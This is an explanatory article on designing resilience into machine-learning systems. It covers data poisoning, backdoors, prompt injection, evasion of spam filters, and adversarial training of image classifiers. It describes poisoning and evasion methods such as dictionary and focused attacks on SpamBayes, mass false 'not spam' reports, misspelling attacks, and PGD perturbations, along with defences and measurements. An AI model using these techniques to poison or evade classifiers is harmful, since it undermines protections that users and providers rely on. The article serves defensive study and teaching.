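# Designing resilience into machine-learning systems trained and used in uncontrolled environments

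## What an uncontrolled environment is, and how robustness differs from resilience

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a developer collects examples of a task and has a computer adjust a mathematical function until it reproduces them. Spam filters, chatbots and the vision systems of cars are all built this way. The developer doesn't have to write out the rules, which for many tasks nobody knows how to do, but anyone who can alter the examples can also change the program.

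An *uncontrolled environment* is a setting in which people other than the developer can influence the training data, the training computers, the inputs or the model itself. Developers often choose to work in one. In *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) note that a company may hand data collection or model building to outsiders to save money or to comply with local data protection law, and then cannot always trust the result. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) use the phrase for streets, factories and remote sites where people can physically tamper with devices.

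### How a model learns

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Image classifiers commonly have millions of them, and large language models have billions. In the simplest kind of training, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer, called its *label*. A *loss function* measures how far the model's answer is from the label as a single number, which is larger for worse answers. The *gradient* of the loss is how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with more examples, often millions of times.

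Suppose a model with one parameter, w, predicts w times its input. w starts at 1, and the only training example has input 2 and label 6. The model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w goes up by 1.6 to 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2, and the loss has dropped to 0.64.

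After training, the developer usually freezes the parameters and puts the model to work on new inputs. Some systems keep learning while in use.

An attacker can exploit the same arithmetic. If the attacker changes the label from 6 to −6, the gradient becomes 2 × (2 + 6) × 2 = 32 and the same step takes w to −2.2. The procedure has worked correctly on the example it was given. The attacker can also leave w alone and use the gradient with respect to the *input* to find which small change to the input would increase the loss fastest.

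### Where an outsider can act

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary for such attacks. It sorts them by the type of system, the stage at which they happen (training or deployment), and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, extract private information or, for generative systems such as chatbots, misuse it. Applying the taxonomy to a particular system produces a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants.

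Training data is the oldest point of entry for attackers. *Data poisoning* means planting or altering training data to change what a model learns. The attacker may want to ruin the model for everyone, make it fail on a few chosen inputs, or create a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when a trigger is present. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker has to train the model to respond to the trigger and then put the trigger in an input. In the taxonomy, poisoning by an attacker who can insert examples but cannot choose their labels is called *clean-label poisoning*.

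When many computers share the training, their owners are a source of risk. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send only updates to a central server, which combines them. NIST calls sending a malicious update model poisoning. The computer that sends it is a *Byzantine worker*, the general term for a machine in shared training that may send arbitrary or malicious results. The server has no access to the data behind an update, so, as Sen and Dasgupta point out, it is hard to tell a malicious update from one sent by an honest participant with unusual data.

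Once the model is in use, anyone who can supply an input can try an *evasion attack*, which means altering the input so that the model errs. The altered input is an *adversarial example*, and the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. In well-known cases, vision systems classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. Language models have a further weakness because they receive both their instructions and the material they read as text. *Prompt injection* is text placed in that material so that the model treats it as instructions. NIST classifies this as "indirect prompt injection", which distinguishes it from hostile text that the user types directly.

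In systems that keep learning, each user correction or click becomes training data, so a user can poison the model without breaking into the system. These systems are supposed to adapt to *concept drift*, which is a real change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Moskalenko and colleagues describe how an attacker can feed in data that imitates such a change, and they report that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish the imitation from real drift.

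Finally, a developer may release an *open-weight model*, one whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. *Tampering* means changing a released model's parameters, usually by further training, to remove its safeguards. The NIST index has no entry for tampering. The only attack it lists under misuse is prompt injection, although NIST observes that protections against misuse have themselves become a target.

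For any of these attacks, the *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim.

### Robustness and its limits

*Robustness* is the ability to keep working correctly under a given attack or disturbance. Two numbers describe a classifier's robustness. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right, and *robust accuracy* is the share it gets right when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel. Sometimes a developer can also supply a *certificate*, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within the limit can change a prediction.

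The words "given" and "stated" are a problem because nobody has managed to list every alteration that a person would consider harmless. A model that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when an image is slightly rotated, its colours shift or a sticker is added. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a benchmark that tested defences meant to generalise against many kinds of attack, including some the defender had not foreseen. The best defence kept 3.3% robust accuracy against its worst attack. They conclude that a single fixed model is unlikely ever to withstand all current and future attacks.

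*Resilience* is robustness together with limited damage under unforeseen attacks and quick recovery from them. Sen and Dasgupta base the difference on timing, with security mechanisms trying to prevent a compromise and resilience keeping the system functioning when prevention has been incomplete. *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, an earlier vision paper on drones and rescue robots by Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), divides the subject into resilience by design, which happens before release, and resilience by reaction, which happens at runtime. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledged that the two are intertwined, since a designer can build in the means to react. Moskalenko and colleagues found that many papers used "resilience" to mean robustness to one kind of disturbance and never measured recovery.

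### A definition with a clock in it

Dai and colleagues turn the idea into conditions that a model can pass or fail. Let K(t) be the set of attack types that the attacker knows at time t. The set only grows, because attackers do not forget. Let M_t be the model in use at time t, and let L(M, K) be the error of model M under the attacks in K. At some moment t′ the attacker discovers a new type of attack and K gets bigger. A defence has *adversarial resilience* if it satisfies four conditions:

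- **Known attacks stay under control.** For times t before t′, L(M_t′, K(t)) ≤ δk.
- **The new attack does limited damage.** L(M_t′, K(t′)) ≤ δu, where δu is at least as large as δk.
- **Recovery is quick.** Within a time Δt of the new attack's arrival there is an updated model with L(M_t′+Δt, K(t′)) ≤ δk.
- **Ordinary performance survives.** The error on unaltered inputs never exceeds δc.

On this account, robustness is resilience at a single instant. δu limits the error over old and new attacks together, so whether a model stays within the limit can depend on how L combines them. If L is an average, nine old attacks with 20% error and a new one with 100% error give 28%, which may look tolerable. If L counts an input as lost whenever any attack in the set succeeds on it, the same model has an error of 100%. For security, Dai and colleagues lean towards the worst case, because an attacker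 who finds a weakness will keep using it.

For example, suppose the developer of an image classifier tolerates worst-case error rates of 25% on known attacks (δk), 65% when a new attack arrives (δu), and 8% on clean images (δc), and allows three days for recovery (Δt).

| Time | What happens | Error, old attacks | Error, old and new attacks | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 10 | The model runs as released | 20% | no new attack yet | 5% |
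| Day 10 | Attackers start using a new kind of alteration | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Day 11 | The developer notices and begins releasing repaired versions | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Day 12 | The repair is half done | 20% | 40% | 6% |
| Day 13 | The repair is complete | 20% | 20% | 6% |

If the error falls steadily from day 11, it drops back below 25% after another 1.75 days, or 2.75 days after the attack began, so the defence passes. With a Δt of two days it would have failed, in good part because nobody noticed the attack for the first day and Δt is measured from the start of the attack. It would also have failed if the repair had raised clean error to 12%, or if the model had learned to handle the new attack but forgotten how to handle an old one.

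Besides that last failure, a developer who wants to learn from attacks in progress faces two other problems. The developer sees only the altered inputs, without labels or the originals. Worse, an attacker who knows that the model learns from what it receives can send inputs meant to poison the update. Dai and colleagues therefore propose an easier version of the problem, *continual adaptive robustness*, in which the developer finds out how the new attack works, perhaps from a published paper or an in-house security team. The developer can then apply the attack to trusted, labelled training data and never needs to learn from the attacker's own inputs. Until the developer knows about the attack, the model must still keep its error within δu using the robustness it already has.

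### Resilience as a sequence of stages

Moskalenko and colleagues approach the subject from systems engineering, and the disturbances they consider include hardware faults and natural drift as well as attacks. They borrow a sequence of four stages from a 2012 report on natural disasters by the US National Academy of Sciences. A system *prepares* by assessing risks, removing known weaknesses and arranging backups. It *absorbs* as much of the disturbance as it can. If it cannot absorb all of it, it should degrade gracefully, for instance by answering "vehicle" when it can no longer tell a van from a lorry, or by declining to answer. Then it *recovers* its lost performance and *adapts* to cope better next time. A more detailed version for AI has seven phases: forecasting, prevention of degradation, detection, response, recovery, adaptation and evolution. This version treats detection as a separate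 phase, and the day lost in the table suggests that this is justified.

Their measurements all come from one curve, performance plotted against time. In the example above, performance is robust accuracy under all the attacks known to the attacker. It drops from 80% to 40% on day 10, stays there for a day and climbs back to 80% over the next two days. The *response time* is one day and the *recovery time* is two. The *attenuation*, the deepest drop, is 40 percentage points. *Rapidity* is attenuation divided by recovery time, here 20 points a day. The total *performance loss* is the area between the curve and its normal level. Here it is 80 point-days, with 40 from the day at the lowest level and 40 from the triangle formed by the two-day recovery.

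An integral index summarizes this as the area under the actual curve divided by the area under the undisturbed curve, averaged over disturbances. Over 30 days, the index is (2,400 − 80) / 2,400, or about 0.97. Over a 10-day window containing the same episode, it would be 0.90, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same window. Moskalenko and colleagues suggest basing the window on the average interval between disturbances.

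A second model keeps 70% accuracy against the new attack, but nobody can update it. In the 20 days after day 10 it loses 200 point-days, and its index is 0.92. It is more robust than the first model but less resilient. Whether it is the worse choice depends on the job. A filter for harmful posts is still useful if it performs badly for a day, so the index is a fair measure of it. The index suits a face-recognition lock less well, because an intruder needs to get in only once and a quick recovery afterwards helps little.

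Moskalenko and colleagues describe black-box tests for obtaining such curves. The tester disturbs the system by changing a few pixels strongly or all of them weakly, then observes the effect. To test drift, the tester swaps the labels of some classes and has the model relearn them. Adaptation counts as successful if performance returns to at least 95% of its earlier level. In machine learning, time in these tests is often measured in batches of data rather than hours. Disturbances of the same size can cause very different amounts of damage, so Moskalenko and colleagues recommend reporting medians and spreads over many runs.

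Statistical assurance requires many runs, each a complete episode of disturbance and recovery. By the bound they use, estimating to within 5 percentage points how often the index falls below a chosen floor, with a 1% chance of error, takes about 920 runs, although fewer are enough when the answer is clear-cut. This may be partly why, by their account, formal verification has dealt almost entirely with robustness and left the speed of recovery unverified.

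They also warn against assuming that the benefits of combined defences add up. Training a network on adversarial examples can make it less tolerant of hardware faults, and one technique for adapting a model to new surroundings makes it easier to evade.

### Why the tester has to know the defence

All of these numbers depend on the attack used to measure them. Suppose a developer compresses every image before classifying it, a defence that researchers have proposed. The developer takes adversarial examples made for the undefended model, runs them through the compressor, and finds that most no longer work, because compression has smoothed away the fine pattern that fooled the classifier. But this test only measures the defence against attackers who don't know about the compressor. It doesn't measure how hard it would be for an informed attacker to find alterations that survive compression.

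An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. They concede that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test against the worst case. In Dai and colleagues' formal game, the defender likewise picks a method first, and then the attacker, who may know that method, picks an attack.

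Robust accuracy is meant to measure a model's accuracy under the worst alteration within the limit. Finding that alteration is infeasible, so testers approximate it with a search, and a poor search finds fewer errors. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and only a certificate gives a lower bound. Nobody can tell from the measured number alone whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak.

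Keeping the defence secret gives little protection. Bagchi and colleagues describe how an attacker who can only query the target model can train an imitation on its answers, craft adversarial examples against the imitation, and expect many of them to work on the original. They also observe that defences built by simulating one known attack offer little or no guarantee once the attacker changes strategy even slightly.

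### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, and systems tied to products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resilient to attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples.

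"Robustness" means something different in law than in machine-learning research. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the relevant article of the Act as using "robustness" for unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" for deliberate attacks. On this reading, resistance to adversarial examples, which researchers call robustness, falls under cybersecurity. The paper also criticises the Act for leaving important terms undefined.

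Developers of systems that keep learning in use must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a lender's model learns only from the borrowers it approved, its training data leaves out the good customers it turned away, and its next version repeats the mistake.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the new dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason given in the preamble is that technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's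 *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. There was therefore no harmonised European standard for judging what an "appropriate level" of robustness or cybersecurity is.

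## Spam filters that learn from mail their attackers send

Much of a spam filter's training data comes from the spammers it is meant to stop. Users label some of the messages by clicking "Report spam" or "Not spam", and the next version of the filter is trained on the result. Spammers also choose what to send to the finished filter, and they regularly test whether their messages arrive. *Phishing* messages, which imitate a bank or another trusted sender to steal passwords or money, can change especially fast. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen observed in *The War Against Spam*, an early report on Gmail's filter, that the source and content of a phishing campaign could change hourly.

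Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that spam filtering had turned into a cat-and-mouse game. Many filter developers had hoped that filters that learned would adapt by themselves and so end the contest with spammers.

### From word counts to a verdict

SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, works with arithmetic simple enough to follow by hand. It gives every word w a score between 0 and 1:

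P(w) = a / (a + b)

Here a is the share of the spam messages in the training data that contain w, and b is the share of the good messages that contain it. Suppose the filter has trained on 1,000 messages of each kind. If "lottery" appeared in 90 spam messages and 10 good ones, it scores 0.9. If "meeting" appeared in 10 spam messages and 90 good ones, it scores 0.1. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which makes little difference here.)

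The filter combines the scores P(w) of the n most informative words using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent pieces of evidence. It computes H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln P(w)), where χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and S, the same formula with 1 − P(w) in place of P(w). H is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and S is close to 1 when they look harmless. The message's score is (1 + H − S) / 2. By default, SpamBayes classifies messages scoring up to 0.15 as good, those above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as "unsure".

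Here is what happens to a message containing three words that score 0.9 when the spammer pads it with words that score 0.1:

| Message | H | S | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three spam words | 0.996 | 0.032 | 0.98 | spam |
| The same, plus three harmless words | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.50 | unsure |
| The same, plus seven harmless words | 0.035 | 0.760 | 0.14 | good |

In one kind of evasion attack, a spammer pads a message with harmless text to get it past the filter, leaving the sales pitch unchanged. The recipient need not see the padding. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last copy of a repeated attachment, and who filled an earlier, invisible copy with the names of reputable websites. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) cites early research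 in which adding a fairly small number of harmless words got about half of all blocked spam through.

Once users have reported enough padded messages, retraining stops the filter from counting "meeting" as a sign of good mail, and the padding loses its effect. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, reports that frequent retraining weakened attacks of this kind. But honest people write "meeting" too, so an attacker can use the same retraining to make the filter mistake good mail for spam.

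Suppose a spammer sends 20 messages full of harmless words, just under 1% of the training mail, and users correctly report them all as spam. The spam score for "meeting" rises only from 0.10 to 0.25, because the filter has seen the word often. The score for a colleague's surname that had appeared in one spam message and nine good ones rises from 0.10 to 0.70. If a good message's ten most telling words were all as rare as the surname, the message's score would rise from almost 0 to 0.87, slightly below the cutoff for the spam folder.

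### Poisoning one message in a hundred

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tried this data poisoning on SpamBayes, using a public collection of 92,189 emails. They assumed an organisation that retrains its filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all its users' mail. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers. The organisation always correctly labelled the attack messages as spam, so this is clean-label poisoning in NIST's terms.

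The attack messages were long lists of words. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages listing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, made the filter misfile 36% of good mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings of real correspondence. Misfiling good mail helps spammers because a user who keeps finding it in the wrong folder may switch the filter off.

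The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet lists contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length might have caught them, though Nelson and colleagues expected attackers to adjust.

A *focused attack* needs far fewer words because it targets one expected message. For instance, a contractor might try to block a rival's bid by sending the customer spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff. In a test on 20 target messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of each target's words and sent 300 attack messages to a 5,000-message inbox changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

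### Trying out a message before learning from it

The better of the two defences in the same paper is *Reject On Negative Impact*, or RONI. The defender tries out each new message on a small scale before adding it to the training data:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from a pool of mail that the defender already trusts.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
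3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more draws, average the results, and discard the new message if it does too much harm.

The training set is deliberately small because one message among 10,000 has too little effect to measure, but the effect of one among 21 is clear. Each test set contained roughly 25 good messages, about half the total. Adding a dictionary-attack message to the training set reduced the number of good messages the filter recognized by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. Any cut-off between these two values let Nelson and colleagues reject every dictionary-attack message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

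RONI failed completely against focused attacks. A focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, and the trusted pool may contain nothing similar, so the poisoned message looks like ordinary spam. The experiment also did not include an adaptive attack, in which a spammer who knew the cut-off might spread the word list over many shorter messages. RONI also requires a clean pool to begin with and up to ten small training runs for every new message.

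When a subscriber to the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adopting RONI, Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something like it intuitively when he trained his filter by hand.

The other defence moves the cut-offs for "spam" and "unsure" rather than correcting the poisoned scores, on the assumption that the attack raises the scores of all mail together. With this defence, good mail no longer landed in the spam folder. However, with 1% of the inbox poisoned, the filter marked almost all the spam as "unsure", leaving the user to sort it.

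### False reports from users

Gmail has far more mail to learn from than SpamBayes had, but its labels are messier. It uses its users' clicks to train its classifiers and to compute a reputation score for each sender. But users report only mistakes, and many never report anything. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, most copies could enter the training data as good mail. The problem is worse for good mail wrongly marked as spam, because hardly anyone checks the spam folder for it. Google used rules of thumb to choose training messages and limit the effect of these errors.

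Spammers can also label mail themselves. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported that some of the most advanced groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Spammers made at least four large attempts to do this on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. This kind of attacker has more control than the one in the SpamBayes experiments because he chooses the labels as well as the text. In the earlier example, 80 "lottery" messages falsely marked as good would lower that word's score from 0.9 to 0.52, which is close to neutral.

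Bursztein recommends three precautions. The provider should limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, or give each further report from the same user less weight. It should compare the new filter with the old one on the same traffic, for instance in a *dark launch*, where the new filter runs without affecting anyone's mail. It should also keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages, which every new filter must classify correctly before release. The golden dataset works much like RONI, except that it tests a whole batch of training data at once. Like RONI, it can miss problems with kinds of messages that its makers did not think to include.

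Bursztein gives no figures for how well these precautions work. Spammers can get around a cap per user with more accounts. He describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, and blames them largely on the limits that websites place on each account or address.

False reports can also harm innocent people, as when a business reports a competitor's messages as abuse. Bursztein therefore advises against punishing a sender based on reports alone.

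### What retraining costs

A filter that never retrains becomes less accurate as spam changes. But every round of retraining needs new labels, computing time and checks, and gives an attacker another chance to get harmful examples into the training data. The checks also delay the updated filter, and a spam campaign may change within the hour.

To catch a new spam campaign early, a filter has to change its behaviour after seeing only a few examples, which also makes it easy to poison with a few examples. Precautions against poisoning slow that response. For instance, a sudden flood of reports from previously quiet accounts could come from a spammer or from victims of a new scam. If the provider discounts the reports, any victims wait longer for protection.

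Secrecy also limits the labels a filter can collect. Gmail could put the least spam-like messages at the top of the spam folder, where users would notice good mail and rescue it. That would produce the labels the filter lacks, but Taylor and colleagues point out that it would also show spammers how close they had come to getting past the filter.

A newer way to ease the shortage of labels is to have a language model review some of the mail. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* announced a model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

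### Reading disguised words

Retraining is a poor defence against misspellings because a word can be misspelled in so many ways. A filter that has learned "l0ttery" still has to learn "lotttery", "l.ottery" and a version with a Cyrillic "о". Most text models make this worse by splitting text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 32,000 entries. A disguised word isn't in the vocabulary, so the model either treats it as unknown or breaks it into fragments that mean little. In one test by Hotoğlu and colleagues, inserting extra characters into the most spam-like words cut a neural filter's accuracy from 98.6% to 64.4%.

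Google's remedy is RETVec (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a *vectorizer*, the component that turns text into numbers before a model processes it.

RETVec encodes up to 16 characters of each word. Every character in every script has a number in the Unicode standard ("o" is 111, zero is 48), and RETVec writes that number as 24 binary digits, so a word becomes 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones. The codes for "lottery" and "l0ttery" differ in only one block of 24. In "l.ottery", the dot shifts every later letter by one block, which makes the code quite different from that of "lottery" even though a person reads the same word.

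A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters turns the 384 digits into 256 numbers, which are the word's coordinates in an abstract space. The network is meant to place a disguised word near the original.

The training data came from word lists in 157 languages, with 88.8 million different entries, plus random strings for variety. Each entry had 20 versions, 16 of them with up to four random deletions, insertions, substitutions or swaps. These changes were random, whereas training an image classifier on altered inputs usually means searching for the worst alteration. Every training batch contained two versions of the same word, and the loss was lower when the network placed them close together and different words far apart.

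**Classifying the message.** The spam classifier then trains on these coordinates instead of on token numbers.

RETVec calculates a vector for any string of characters from its spelling alone, so it can represent any new spelling a spammer invents. It takes up less than a megabyte because it doesn't store a table of known words.

To test it, Bursztein and colleagues trained the same small language model to sort news stories by topic with different vectorizers. They then ran three published attacks that alter characters, on 1,000 stories each, and averaged the results:

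| Vectorizer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece (fixed vocabulary) | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| fastText (word fragments) | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| RETVec's encoding without the network | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

Nearly all the protection in this test comes from the character encoding. The network adds only about a percentage point, but it improved resilience to heavy random misspelling by up to 15%. RETVec was weakest against deleted characters. The attacks still succeeded almost half the time, and nobody had designed them to target RETVec, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

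Google (2023) reported that replacing Gmail's old vectorizer with RETVec raised spam detection by 38%, lowered false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, by 83%. According to the RETVec paper, the 38% is the share of the spam missed by the old model that the new one caught, with false positives held at 0.8%. The share of all spam caught rose by only about 0.51 percentage points, which implies that the old model missed roughly 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%, still a lot of messages at Gmail's scale.

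RETVec is unusual among defences in making a system cheaper to run, but it has drawbacks. A larger language model pre-trained with it scored 79.1 on a general language benchmark, compared with 79.6 with SentencePiece, and the researchers found no good way to use RETVec in models that generate text.

Large language models can recognize many kinds of disguised spam without a special encoder. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, a 2025 study of text-message spam, GPT-4's accuracy stayed between 98.7% and 99.7% across the attacks tested.

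### When the spam is well written

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in their dataset by April 2025 (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). For *business email compromise*, where the sender typically poses as a boss or supplier, the figure was 14%. Detectors of AI text make mistakes, so the researchers measured their detector's false alarms on mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

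Attackers mostly used language models to remove errors and to produce many versions of the same message. According to Columbia Engineering, their strategies had not changed. But error-free prose removes clues that filters relied on. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), phishing messages written by language models were closer in wording and context to legitimate mail than older phishing was.

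Spam filters trained on old mail can do worse than chance on new mail. Hotoğlu and colleagues took six neural filters that had scored 97% to 99% on the Enron collection, a standard set of emails from the 2000s, and tested them on 500 spam and 500 good messages written by AI. Five of the filters classified only 32% to 46% of the messages correctly. The sixth, DistilBERT, which had first learned from a large body of general text, scored 71%. The paper attributes the errors to missed spam, but its tables label spam and good mail inconsistently, so the results could also mean that the filters rejected good messages because a machine had written them.

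Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, without retraining them. They scored the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on machine-written phishing than on human-written phishing. The best detector, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and the widely used SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. Chen and colleagues caution that the two sets of messages also differed in other ways, so the language models may not account for the whole drop.

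The more controlled tests, which used the same 1,600 phishing messages reworded by three methods, are more informative. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mainly swapped in synonyms, but 0.46 when a language model could rewrite more freely. The messages it missed had the same purpose but contained fewer explicit demands to log in or hand over information. SecureNet also caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek's model, while a simpler detector called XGBoost caught 87.8%. A provider that retrains its filter on the output of one language model therefore can't assume that the filter will catch the output of another.

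Results are better in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), which reports 94.3% accuracy in a deployment setting for a detector that cleans up the text first. It also finds its models resilient to phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because Chen and colleagues' results varied so much between generators and this test covers only two.

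Tests on working email services are rarer. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* used 63 messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Teesside University, Yahoo blocked 90% of them, but Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Both results could be true, because Google's figure covers all the mail Gmail receives, much of it crude and sent in bulk, and 63 carefully written messages would not visibly change it.

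A filter that judges more than the text is more likely to catch spam. Bursztein advises combining several kinds of evidence so that a spammer has to get past all of them at once. Sender reputation, for example, doesn't depend on how well a message reads. But by the time of Taylor and colleagues' report, spammers were already evading reputation checks by sending mail from free accounts at reputable providers.

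## Image classifiers trained on worst-case inputs

The developer of an image classifier can carry out an attack before any attacker does, whereas the developer of a spam filter usually learns about a new trick from the spam that uses it. *Adversarial training* means searching for the most damaging small change to each training image, then training the model to classify the altered image correctly. The developer controls the training data and the computers, but not the inputs the model receives in use. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows the model's parameters, can alter every pixel slightly, and wants the model to give a wrong answer.

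Much of the testing uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit lets the attacker raise or lower each one by up to 8, which is written as 8/255 and is about 3% of the range.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of its 3,072 inputs, scaled between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

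Changing one input by 8/255 moves the score by only 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A cat picture that scored 0.5 now scores −0.46, and the classifier answers "dog".

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the shift from the deliberate attack. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on noise chosen by an attacker.

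Although neural networks are nonlinear, they often behave almost linearly over very small changes to their input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input then gives approximately how much the loss changes with each input value, just as the weights of a linear model give how much its output changes.

### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), put an attacker inside the average:

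min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the parameters of the model f, and L the loss. The change δ has one entry per input. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker could cause on that image within the limit. In the outer minimization, the developer tries to make that loss small by adjusting θ.

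Developers approximate the inner maximum with *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. (Despite the name, the attacker uses it to climb the loss.) The settings below are those of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and are common on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the limit to each input.
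2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input.
3. Move each input by 2/255, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. If an input is now more than 8/255 from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten moves.
6. Update the model's parameters using the altered images and their original labels.

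For example, suppose one colour value starts at 100 and the random change takes it to 103. Three positive gradients in a row take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative because the rest of the picture has changed, the value drops to 106. All 3,072 values in the picture move like this at once.

An older form of the method took only one large step, which requires much less computation but can leave a model open to attackers who take several. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each round of training with the ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. Once trained, the classifier runs as fast as any other of its size.

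### Defences that only hid the gradient

Training on worst-case inputs takes a lot of computation, which encouraged researchers to look for shortcuts. They proposed compressing the image or rounding its pixel values before classifying it, adding random changes, or using a second model to clean up the image. Many of these defences did very well against PGD.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and the other partly. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on such gradients.

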